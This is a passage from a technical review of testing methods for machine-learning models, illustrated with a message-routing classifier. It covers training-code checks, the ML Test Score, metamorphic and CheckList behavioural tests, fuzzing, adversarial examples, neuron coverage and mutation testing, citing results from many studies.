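Testing whether the model can fit a handful of examples perfectly would expose this bug. A model given ten blank messages must give them all the same answer, so it gets at most six right. Yan's version of the test trains on ten examples and fails unless every prediction is correct. The examples have to be distinguishable, because even a correct model would fail on identical examples with different labels. The test doesn't detect scrambled labels, because a model can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones.

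The team can also take one training step and confirm that every trainable weight has changed. This check finds layers that the model never uses or that the programmer forgot to give to the optimizer. It doesn't show that the weights changed in the right direction, and it raises false alarms on sound designs in which some layers have zero gradients in the first step.

A test that compares output with a stored reference, sometimes called a "golden test", finds unintended changes, such as a calculation that someone accidentally altered while tidying the training code. Like a differential test, it treats the old version's mistakes as correct. Breck and colleagues advise against golden tests that partly train a model and compare it with an earlier one. Failures in these tests reveal little about the cause, the tests can be flaky because training varies between runs, and developers are tempted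 to overwrite the stored file without investigating.

A reference value from another source avoids the first problem. If a model gives the right team a probability of 0.5 for one message and 0.25 for another, the average loss should be $(-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25)/2 \approx 1.04$. A developer can calculate this value on paper before writing the loss function.

Wen and colleagues apply the same principle to large models. They compare each part of training with something that the code under test did not produce, such as the original release or a separate calculation. They found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent. Comparisons of individual parts were the first to find 29 of the 32, partly because some comparisons ran before any training. Better evidence for comparing parts is that at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the checks on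 whole runs. *TTrace* (2025) describes another comparison tool, for training spread over many processors, and reports that the tool found all 11 known silent bugs the researchers reproduced and three new ones.

### How many real faults the tests find

Wang and colleagues matched an existing catalogue of deep-learning faults to the unit tests they had seen in projects:

| Part of the code | Fault | Possible test |
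|---|---|---|
| Layers | A layer is missing | Count the layers |
| Loss function | The loss is wrong | Compare it with a known value |
| Metrics | Validation goes wrong | Check that the score is in the expected range |
| Data utilities | The training data are poor | Check the labels and the amount of data |
| Hardware use | The code doesn't use the graphics processor properly | Check which processors are available |

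They found few or no tests for some common faults, including having too many or too few layers and using the wrong activation function (the formula a layer applies to its results). They suggest a test that checks the activation function's name. This would catch an accidental change, but a developer who chose the wrong function would put the same wrong name in the test.

Two of the researchers made the matches separately and mostly agreed, but they did not run the tests against the faults. They proposed that others inject known faults into projects to see whether tests notice. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, did this with a library of 18 checks that run on one batch, typically in about a second. (An earlier tool, which *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) describes, also derived its checks from a catalogue of common mistakes.) Gwardys put 17 kinds of silent fault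 into 103 working models and counted an alarm only if the same model passed without the fault. These are the results for six of them:

| Injected fault | Weights change after one step | Loss falls on one batch | All 18 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model never uses a layer | 82% | 0% | 96% |
| Optimizer lacks the last layer | 82% | 5% | 96% |
| Learning rate is zero | 82% | 89% | 96% |
| Half the input never reaches the model | 5% | 8% | 96% |
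| Code trains a layer that should stay fixed | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Examples in a batch affect each other | 0% | 0% | 65% |

The weight check, which also looked for invalid numbers in the output, reaches only 82% because it failed on 18% of the models even without a fault. Gwardys then froze the library and tried it on 191 models from families it had not been tried on before. The 18 checks found 78% of the injected faults, the weight check 40% and the loss check 22%. A smoke test found none, because Gwardys picked faults that don't cause crashes. The loss check only required the loss to fall by 10% within 100 steps, so a check that required the model to fit the batch perfectly might find more faults.

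The 78% is probably too high for everyday work, because Gwardys wrote the library, chose the faults and designed the checks to catch them. The checks cover a smaller share of the real bugs in two collections. Of 28 reproduced bugs from the first, all in programs that use PyTorch, 13 crashed, six turned out to be questions and nine were silent. The checks could in principle detect three of those nine and three of 18 silent training errors from the second collection, or six of 27 in total. Gwardys reproduced five of these six, and the library flagged all five, two as failures and three as warnings. One of the five was the fault that Wang and colleagues describe, in which a model with a single output always has zero loss.

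A warning alone is weak evidence, because the checks produced a warning or a failure for 23% of the 191 unseen models without any injected fault. Gwardys therefore suggests looking for warnings that are new since the last code change. Still, the checks found a real bug in a published image model, whose predictions for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

The limit of six in 27 applies only to checks of the model. Most of the other bugs were in the training loop, the data handling or the software that spreads training over many machines. In one, the code shuffled the inputs and the labels separately. Before writing the shuffling function, a developer could write an ordinary unit test that passes three labelled messages through it and checks that each keeps its label.

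Different checks also find different faults. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports four silent faults that reached a training run that used low-precision numbers. Of the three checks in use, only one could find the second fault, and a different one was the only check that could find the fourth.

### The ML Test Score

Breck and colleagues turned experience at Google into an early checklist, the ML Test Score. It has 28 tests in four groups of seven:

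| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data | A schema describes the inputs; the code that computes them has tests |
| Model | A simpler model is not better; quality is sufficient for every important group of users |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible; the team can return to an earlier model |
| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in live use |

A team gets one point for each test that runs automatically and regularly, and half a point for each test it carries out by hand and documents. It adds up each group separately, and the final score is the lowest of the four totals:

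$$S = \min(S_{\text{data}}, S_{\text{model}}, S_{\text{infrastructure}}, S_{\text{monitoring}})$$

If the router's team scores 5 for data, 4 for infrastructure, 2 for its model and 0.5 for monitoring, its ML Test Score is 0.5. According to Breck and colleagues, a system that scores 1 or less may have serious holes in its reliability, and a score above 3 is strong enough for critical systems.

The minimum rule stops a team from making up for missing monitoring with extra data checks. It also keeps scores low before training, however well a team tests its data, because the team can complete most of the data group by then but little of the model and monitoring groups. Every test within a group counts the same, so teams can start with the easiest. Breck and colleagues adjusted the score bands to fit Google's systems, but they don't report whether systems with higher scores failed less often.

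The checklist also leaves out ordinary software practices, such as good unit-test coverage, that its creators still consider necessary. When they interviewed 36 Google teams, they found that no test on the list was in place at more than 80% of them. Comparing training inputs with live inputs was among the least common tests, although differences between the two had caused problems for many teams.

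No single checklist has replaced the ML Test Score. *Project smells* (2022) takes up the idea of measuring a project's readiness and presents mllint, a program that analyses the software quality of machine-learning projects. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) notes that the ML Test Score was designed for traditional machine learning, and proposes an automatic release check for products built on language models. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) gives such products a readiness score based on the measured performance of a particular setup, including its response time. Such a score rises only if the results improve, whereas a team can raise its ML Test Score by adding a test that its model fails.

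## Testing a model's behaviour without a list of right answers

Clean data and working training code can still produce a model that has learned the wrong thing. Teams usually check for this by comparing the model's answers with labels, but labelling data by hand takes time. Metamorphic testing needs no labels, because it compares the model's answers with one another. A team can also write small tests of a single ability, compare several models' answers to the same input, or score the model on named subgroups of its labelled data. Teams can write most of these tests before the model exists, but few write them at all.

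### Relations between answers

A metamorphic test takes an input $x$, changes it in a known way to get $T(x)$, and runs the model $f$ on both. It passes if

$$R\big(f(x),\, f(T(x))\big)$$

is true, where $R$ is the relation that the two outputs should have. For a program that squares numbers, $T$ could reverse the sign and $R$ could be equality, because $x^2 = (-x)^2$. The tester doesn't need to know either square. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. He points out that a team writes a relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs.

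Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers. Most of them are invariance relations, in which a change that shouldn't matter leaves the output as it was. For the message router, changing the customer's name should not change the team. In a directional relation, the change should push the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding a sentence about a stranger's login, for example, should not make account security less likely:

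```python
def check_name(team, text):
    assert team(text.replace("Anna", "Omar")) == team(text)

def check_login(prob, text):
    longer = text + " Someone else has logged in to my account."
    assert prob(longer, "account security") >= prob(text, "account security")
```

Symmetry relations apply to inputs that come in pairs. If the company adds a second model to decide whether two messages report the same problem, swapping the messages shouldn't change its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried this on two models trained to spot duplicate questions. Swapping the questions changed one model's answer for 4.4% of the pairs and the other's for 2.2%.

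Sometimes swapping two names in a question should change the answer. A model that is told Charles I was the father of Charles II should answer "father" when asked what Charles I was to Charles II, and "son" when the names are reversed. The three language models that Cho and colleagues tested broke this kind of relation between answers 80% of the time, the highest failure rate among the 36 relations they tried.

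### How 60 changed labels become 45 failures

Suppose the router's team takes 200 unlabelled messages and has a language model reword each one in five harmless ways, without trying to fool the router. The router picks a different team for the reworded message in 60 of the 1,000 pairs (6.0%).

The support manager then reads all 1,000 pairs and finds 15 rewordings that changed the meaning, all of them among the 60. In one, "The kettle arrived broken and I'd like my money back" became "The kettle never arrived and I'd like my money back", so the router correctly switched from returns to deliveries. Excluding these 15 false alarms leaves 45 real failures among 985 valid pairs, or 4.6%.

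If the manager had read only the 60 pairs with changed labels, she would have found the same 15 false alarms, but she couldn't have known that the other 940 pairs were valid. If an alteration changes a message's meaning but the label stays the same, the test passes even though the router may have missed a real difference.

The 45 failures could come from nine messages that fail in all five versions or from 45 messages that fail in one version each. The failures could therefore affect anywhere from 4.5% to 22.5% of the 200 messages, so the team should count failing messages as well as failing pairs.

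Passing these tests doesn't show that the router is right, because it can be consistently wrong. If it sends all six versions of a billing complaint to returns, every test passes. Cho and colleagues measured how often tests miss errors by running theirs on labelled datasets. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but the relation failed in only about a quarter of those. In another 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was correct. Some of these failures were false alarms, but in others the model got the changed input wrong, an error that can't be detected from the original input's label.

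### Who decides that a relation holds

Cho and colleagues found that 18% of about 550,000 tests broke the relation being tested. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old. The researchers read more than 900 of the failures and judged 62% to be real. They had drawn equal numbers from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all failures could be different.

False alarms were most often caused by changes to the input that went too far or not far enough. For example, a transformation meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul". In tasks with free-text answers, the program that compared outputs also made mistakes, such as treating two ways of saying "unknown" as different answers. The router avoids this second problem because it chooses from five fixed team names.

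Automatic filters can remove bad rewordings, but they also miss some and remove some good ones. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) changed influential words in texts that small models had classified correctly, then filtered out versions that seemed to alter the meaning or read unnaturally. When they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, filtering reduced one model's failure rate from 17.57% to 1.71%. The same model sorted software issues into bugs, enhancements and questions, a task much like the router's. When a language model rewrote those issues, filtering reduced the failure rate only from 11.08% to 8.48%.

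The filters may have removed real failures, so the drop to 1.71% doesn't mean that nine in ten of the failures were false. In a sample from all the tasks, people judged that 66 of the 108 rewordings rejected by the meaning filter still deserved their original label. The other filter removed clumsy sentences, which real customers often write. Bad rewordings can also get through. One of Chen and Besenk's own examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into praise for "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its scores pass both filters.

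It is safer to decide which rewordings are valid before the tested model answers them, because a team that reviews only the failures has a motive to explain them away. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* describes a procedure for deciding this in advance.

In that 2026 study, two AI judges independently compared each rewritten question with the original on four criteria, and the researchers dropped the rewrite if either judge failed it on any criterion. Having people check a sample is still worthwhile. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people check about 1,250 pairs from a similar automatic procedure, and these reviewers confirmed that 92% to 98% of the pairs asked the same thing, depending on the dataset. An 8% error rate in the rewordings would exceed the router's entire 6% failure rate.

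Replacing "phone" with "tablet" is harmless if technical support handles both, but not if the company sends faulty tablets straight to returns. Even a perfect judge of meaning can't decide how the company wants to route its messages, so somebody who knows the support desk has to approve the rule.

That person also has to decide how strict the rule should be. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that a weak relation misses failures and a strong one raises false alarms. `check_login` is weak because a router that ignores the added sentence passes it. A stronger version would require account security to become the router's first choice. That would catch the faulty router, but it is correct only if the company wants every report of a strange login to go to account security, even when the rest of the message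 is about a refund.

Language models can suggest relations, but people still have to check them. Zheng and colleagues reviewed 93 studies. In one of these, ChatGPT proposed relations for nine systems, and many were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. A later method combined a model's checks of its own proposals with feedback from experts. For one safety-engineering program, it found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

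### Small tests of one ability

A tester can sometimes write one right answer for a whole group of simple inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues call such a group a minimum functionality test and model it on the unit test. The router's team could use the template "Someone has {hacked, broken into, taken over} my {account, profile, login}", which produces nine messages that all belong to account security.

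Their method, CheckList, helps testers think of such tests by using a table with a row for each ability, such as handling negation, typos, names or the order of events, and a column for each of three test types (minimum functionality, invariance and directional). Testers consider which test would fit each cell. In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on commercial models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Google's model failed on 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor". The models from Google, Microsoft and Amazon failed on nearly every sentence with neutral words between a negation and a word of praise.

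The researchers also gave CheckList to the Microsoft team responsible for one of these models. The team had already tested the model extensively, but in a session of about five hours they thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs they hadn't known about.

In a more controlled study, 18 people with experience of language processing spent two hours testing a model that spots duplicate questions. Six worked without help, six received a list of abilities, and six received the list and a tool for writing templates. These are the averages per person:

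| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list seems to have made most of the difference. Templates multiplied the examples per test by 40 but hardly raised the number of bugs found, and with six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could be chance. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, although a new rater's scores were nearly identical overall. The study only measured bug finding, so it can't show whether CheckList leads to better models.

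### Subgroups and second opinions

Subgroup scores can reveal weaknesses that an average hides, such as low accuracy on messages in capitals, but they require labels. Suppose 40 of the router's 1,000 held-out messages are in capitals, and it gets 20 of them right. With so few examples, its accuracy on all such messages could be from about 35% to 65%, and the team may have to label more of them to find out how bad the problem is.

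A model can also score well on a subgroup of the data and still fail simple cases of the same kind. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models that were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on film reviews containing a negation. On a minimum functionality test made of short sentences with neutral words between the negation and the praise, the same models failed 74.0% and 30.2% of the time. A review that contains "not" usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, and the models may have relied on those. The subgroup score measures how well a model copes with the negations in the dataset, whereas the minimum functionality test checks whether it can handle a particular kind of negation.

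Differential testing compares outputs with each other instead of with labels. Developers can compare old and new versions of a program, or run several models on the same input and look at the cases where they disagree. If a message has only one right team and two models choose different teams, at least one model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a tool called DeepXplore that used this idea to find thousands of mistakes that models for self-driving cars made in rare situations.

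Comparing the two routers from separate training runs can miss errors that both make. Each router gets 900 of 1,000 messages right, including 50 that the other gets wrong. They therefore disagree on at least those 100 messages, and a reviewer who reads them finds half of each router's errors. Both routers are wrong about another 50 messages, and if they make the same mistake on each one, the comparison finds none of these errors. Models that learned from the same mislabelled examples are especially likely to share mistakes.

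### Results on recent models

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in their original wording, and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common result across the different wordings. But these two results differed on 13.9% of the questions, and on 29.7% the model's results varied with the wording, for example right for one and wrong for another. The gains and losses barely changed overall accuracy because they cancelled out.

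In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) used logic puzzles to avoid invalid rewordings. Each puzzle described a line of people and asked a yes-or-no question about the two at the ends. They then replaced statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy". The two statements are equivalent by definition, so any change in the model's answer is a real failure.

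On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 79.2% of pairs when it did no reasoning first, and in 99.4% at high reasoning effort. The results were worse in a separate test with 2,048 people, which also changed how the puzzles were presented:

| Reasoning effort (2,048 people) | Same answer to both | Original correct | Reworded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
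| High | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

At low effort the model was more consistent but less accurate, so a team that measured only consistency would have chosen the worse setting. On the reworded puzzles, the model's low-effort accuracy was barely above chance.

Other recent models also handle most rewordings correctly, but not all. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on altered versions of questions they had already answered correctly. A certified tester checked every altered version. Both models still got more than 90% right. Because the researchers selected only questions the models had answered correctly, random variation alone could have lowered the scores. The models made the most errors when all the options were replaced with irrelevant ones and "none of the above" was added.

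*Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that larger models generally fail less often on any single rewording, but still have failures when judged by their worst result across several rewordings. Stable answers also have more than one possible explanation. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 judged changes to program code about as well after harmless edits as before, but cautions that a model could recognise examples from its training data despite such edits.

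These results are a poor guide to a small model like the router. Chen and Besenk note that companies often prefer small models for such tasks because they are faster, cheaper and easier to keep private. After filtering, Chen and Besenk still found failures in every small model they tested.

### Why few teams use these tests

These methods are well established in research. Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, called metamorphic testing the most popular technique in the field. CheckList won the best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2020, according to Microsoft Research. Terragni lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used metamorphic testing. But such tests are rare in public machine-learning projects, and *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) describes industrial adoption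 as limited.

A common explanation is that finding relations requires domain knowledge. In 2019, Sherin and colleagues already saw finding relations as the main challenge. The explanation is convincing for specialised software but less so for the router, because anyone on the support desk could say that a customer's name shouldn't affect the routing. However, a data scientist who never talks to the support desk may not think to ask.

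The time people spend checking may matter more. Terragni argues that one good relation almost certainly takes less work than labelling even a fraction of the test cases it can generate. That is true of mechanical changes such as swapping names, which need little review, but less clear for free rewordings. If the support manager needs 15 seconds to check each of the 1,000 pairs, she spends more than four hours, in which she could have labelled many messages. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In Chen and Besenk's experiments, producing and checking a version with a language model took 4.7 seconds on average, so 1,000 would take about 80 minutes.

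Tools are another obstacle. Sherin and colleagues called for more publicly available ones, and practitioners surveyed by Cannavale and colleagues often said the tools fit poorly with the software they already used. But a relation as simple as `check_name` needs no special tool.

Terragni also points out that a team can't tell from a broken relation what to repair, since the cause may lie anywhere in the model's parameters or its training data. The team might add training examples, change the cleaning code or send doubtful messages to a person. This uncertainty makes the tests less attractive, but it can't by itself explain why they are rare, because nearly every team calculates a held-out score, and a low score has the same drawback. A held-out score does give the team a single number for choosing between models, whereas the team would have to consider 45 failures message by message.

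Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten relations of their own, run them automatically with their other tests and watch whether the failure rate rises. Tracking the rate makes individual false alarms less of a problem. If the same 15 bad rewordings stay in the test set, they will add a similar number of false alarms each time, so a jump from 60 changed labels to 110 still needs investigating.

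### What a team can write before training

Most of these tests describe what the model should do, so they don't depend on how it works:

| Test | What can be ready before training | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relations | The rules, the inputs and the review of rewordings | Rules that come from studying the model's errors |
| Minimum functionality tests | The templates and their answers | Tests for weaknesses nobody expected |
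| Subgroup scores | The subgroups and their labels | Subgroups that only the errors reveal |
| Differential tests | The inputs and the rule for comparing answers | The comparison, which needs at least two models |

Some methods need a trained model from the start. Chen and Besenk chose which words to change by measuring how much each one influenced the model's prediction. Testers may also have to wait for a model before choosing some settings. Cho and colleagues looked at sample outputs before deciding how similar two free-text answers must be to count as the same. The router outputs exact team names, so comparing them needs no such setting, but a directional test might need a tolerance for tiny changes in probability.

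Writing the tests early also makes the review of rewordings fairer, because reviewers don't yet know which ones the model will fail and so can't reject them to excuse its failures. The support manager could approve the 985 valid rewordings in January, before the router is built.

The drawback is that a team can only test for problems it has thought of. In the CheckList study, people who worked without help covered about three abilities on average, while those with a list covered more than seven. The router's team wrote its test for messages in capitals only after customers complained in June. A list that included changes of letter case might have prompted that test in January.

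## Searching for failures and measuring whether the tests suffice

A program can search for failures that nobody thought to test for. The search needs a rule for recognising a failure, such as a metamorphic relation or a disagreement between two models. It also needs a rule for when to stop, since there is always another input to try. Researchers first based this rule on how many of the model's units the tests activate, but this measure has been a poor indicator of how well the tests find faults. Planting faults and counting how many the tests detect is more informative, but takes far more computation. All of these methods are rare in public machine-learning projects.

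### Random and guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In conventional software, the tester can often just watch for crashes. That isn't enough for the message router, which returns a team name even for gibberish. A fuzzer for the router could add typos to real messages and report any message that the router then sends to a different team.

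Random fuzzing is easy to set up but inefficient. In a message of 200 letters, there are 200 × 25 = 5,000 ways to replace one letter and about 12.4 million ways to replace two. If the router takes five milliseconds per message, trying every pair of replacements would take about 17 hours for that one message.

Guided fuzzing uses earlier results to choose the next input. The fuzzer could find the single replacement that most reduces the probability of the right team, keep it, and then look for the best second one. This takes about 10,000 attempts, or 50 seconds, but it can miss two typos that cause a failure only when combined. It also requires the router's probabilities, not just its answers.

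*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) guided the search with gradients, which show how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The tool takes several models for the same task and alters an input step by step until one model disagrees with the others. Starting from 2,000 inputs per model, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each of 15 models, taking about a second per failure on a laptop. One driving model correctly steered left when shown a photo but steered right, towards the guardrail, when shown a slightly darker copy.

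This kind of search needs access to the models' weights, rules that keep the inputs realistic, and models that differ enough to disagree. When two models' training data differed by one example in 60,000, the tool found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. The number of failures is also a poor measure of the number of problems, because many failing images can have the same cause, as Pei and colleagues point out.

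### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, to make a model give a wrong answer. For images, the limit is often the largest change $\varepsilon$ allowed to any pixel. The search then looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

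Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ the right answer, $h$ the model, $L$ the loss, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ the largest change to any pixel. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

Text has no counterpart to a slightly brighter pixel, so the limit usually applies to characters or words. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that classifies pairs of questions as equivalent or not. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it from "not equivalent" to "equivalent".

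Each attempt takes far less time than training. For one large image model, Pei and colleagues report that computing a prediction and its gradient takes about 120 milliseconds, while training takes up to seven days on the same processor. If the search finds no failure, a better search might still find one.

The share of messages that an adversarial search can spoil also differs from the error rate in ordinary use. A search might fool the router on 80% of messages even if the router gets 92% of live messages right. The 80% matters if somebody has a reason to attack. For example, a thief might want reports of a stolen account to go to the wrong team. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) warn in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that a team testing only with adversarial examples could miss failures on ordinary but tricky inputs.

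### Simulation

With driving software, each output affects the next input. If the car steers slightly left, its camera records a different view of the road a moment later. A test on stored pictures can't capture this effect. In the guardrail example, the model only chose a steering direction for one picture, and whether a car would have crashed depends on how the model would have handled the pictures that followed.

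At each step, a simulator generates what the car's sensors would detect, passes this to the driving software, and moves the car according to the software's response. The tester must supply the roads, the other road users and a definition of failure, such as coming within half a metre of a pedestrian.

The search then varies the scenario. Five settings, such as the car's speed and the amount of rain, with ten values each give 100,000 scenarios. Running them all at 30 seconds each would take one computer about 35 days. A guided search can save time by starting from near misses, for example by making the pedestrian step out slightly earlier in a scenario where the car only just stopped in time.

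Building a realistic simulator is expensive, and a failure found in one might come from an unrealistic detail. Altering recorded pictures is cheaper. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one tool that applies geometric changes to road images and another that adds rain or snow. These tools can show that a model steers differently in bad weather, but not whether the car would recover.

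### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Programmers often use code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, to judge whether they have tested enough. If no test sends the router an empty message, the lines that handle empty messages never run, and a coverage report will show that they were missed.

Code coverage reveals almost nothing about how well the model itself has been tested. A neural network typically runs the same lines of code for every input, multiplying numbers by the weights that hold what it learned. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code for each of their models.

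They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A network consists of units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test input drives above a threshold $t$:

$$\text{NC}(T,t)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N : \max_{x\in T}\text{out}(n,x)>t\}\big|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of units, $T$ is the set of test inputs, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of unit $n$ for input $x$, rescaled so that each layer's outputs run from 0 to 1. A toy network with one layer of six units might respond to two messages like this:

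| Unit | Message A | Message B | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, message A alone covers units 1 and 6, so coverage is 2/6, or 33%. Message B adds units 2 and 4, which raises coverage to 67%. With a threshold of 0.75, the two messages together cover only 33%. Coverage doesn't depend on whether the network routed either message correctly.

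Real networks are just as sensitive to the threshold. With the same 5,000 inputs per task, Ren and colleagues measured average coverage of 97% for the language model Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25 and 37% at 0.75. This sensitivity may also help explain why the ten random inputs that Pei and colleagues used covered at most 34% of a model's units, while *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of them.

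### Whether neuron coverage helps to find faults

Early studies supported neuron coverage and its variants by adding adversarial examples to a test set and showing that coverage rose. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed that the larger number of tests could by itself explain the rise. They used a variant that divides each neuron's normal range into 1,000 sections and measures the share of sections the tests reach. A set of 5,000 images covered 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

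They then compared test sets of equal size on nine pairs of models and datasets. Coverage of units generally did not correlate with the model's failure rate. Surprise coverage, which measures how widely the test inputs differ from the training data in the activity they cause, did better. One version correlated at least moderately with the failure rate for more than half of the pairs.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage as a target when searching for failures. They changed two adversarial attacks to reward activating more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the attacks' success, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 results.

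Some loss of success was to be expected, because a search that must raise coverage as well as fool the model has less freedom within the same limit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using coverage to steer a search, but weaker evidence against using it to judge existing tests. The equal-size comparison by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to the second use.

Defenders of coverage reply that its purpose is to make tests more varied. In one of the original DeepXplore experiments, adding coverage as a goal reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776 but increased measured diversity from 238 to 283. However, DeepXplore measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image, so the increase may mean only that the images changed more.

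In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that counting units one by one is a mistake, because the units in a layer work together. They proposed measuring how much the outputs in each layer vary, separately and together, and reported that this measure tracked both how varied a test set was and how well it revealed errors.

Kim and colleagues found that this measure can't serve as a stopping rule. If two tests drive a unit to +10 and −10, the variance of its output is 100. Adding tests that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though the team has tested more. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Across 20 random orders of the same images, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so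 a team can't use it to work out how much testing remains.

Kim and colleagues still defend the general idea of coverage. They consider it wrong to judge coverage by adversarial examples alone, because a test set of only rare cases may reveal many faults yet leave most ordinary behaviour untested. The objection to the earlier experiments is fair, but it doesn't show that covering more units is useful. They recommend comparing coverage measures on a variety of real or planted faults.

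### What adequate testing means for large models

Most of this research used image models. Ren and colleagues tried seven coverage measures on language models with up to seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared adversarial texts with texts that contained similar alterations but didn't change the model's answer. The adversarial texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the others did. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the texts being new, not from the model getting them wrong.

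The measures were better at detecting variety. They responded as hoped to a wider spread of inputs in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model type, and to a better balance of categories in 30. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a search, the search produced 3% or 5% more adversarial examples (the paper gives both figures).

That gain is small for the computing involved. Yuan and colleagues found that tests guided by older measures spent over 80% of their time calculating coverage, although rewriting the calculations made them more than 100 times faster. For measures that track combinations of units, the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the model. A layer of 4,000 units contains about eight million pairs. Outsiders also can't measure the units of a model whose weights are secret.

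Some newer work measures coverage of something other than units. *RACC* (2026) takes tests of whether a language model resists harmful requests and counts the safety-related concepts they activate inside the model.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) counts the requirements in a prompt that asks a model to write code. One example prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Two tests of ordinary averages run every line of this version, so code coverage is 100%, but neither tests the −1 rule.

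The method uses a language model to match tests with requirements. It increases the model's attention to one requirement and counts that requirement as covered if this raises the model's confidence that the test follows from the prompt. On two sets of programming tasks, tests generated to cover the prompt found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests generated to cover the code.

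These results are about programs that a model wrote, not the model's own behaviour, and the matching depends on a model's judgement. But the router's team could apply the idea by listing its requirements by hand and marking those that have a test. The team can write the list before training, and it doesn't depend on how many units the model has.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures the tests themselves. In conventional software, a tool makes many copies of a program and plants one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. The mutation score, as *DeepMutation* (2018) defines it, is the share of these faulty copies, or mutants, that the tests detect:

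$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants detected}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

For a learned model, the tool can plant a fault in the training data (for example, by changing some labels), in the training code or in the finished network. If the fault is in the data or the code, the tool must retrain the model. Scores vary between training runs even without a fault, so a low score from one run is weak evidence that the fault had an effect.

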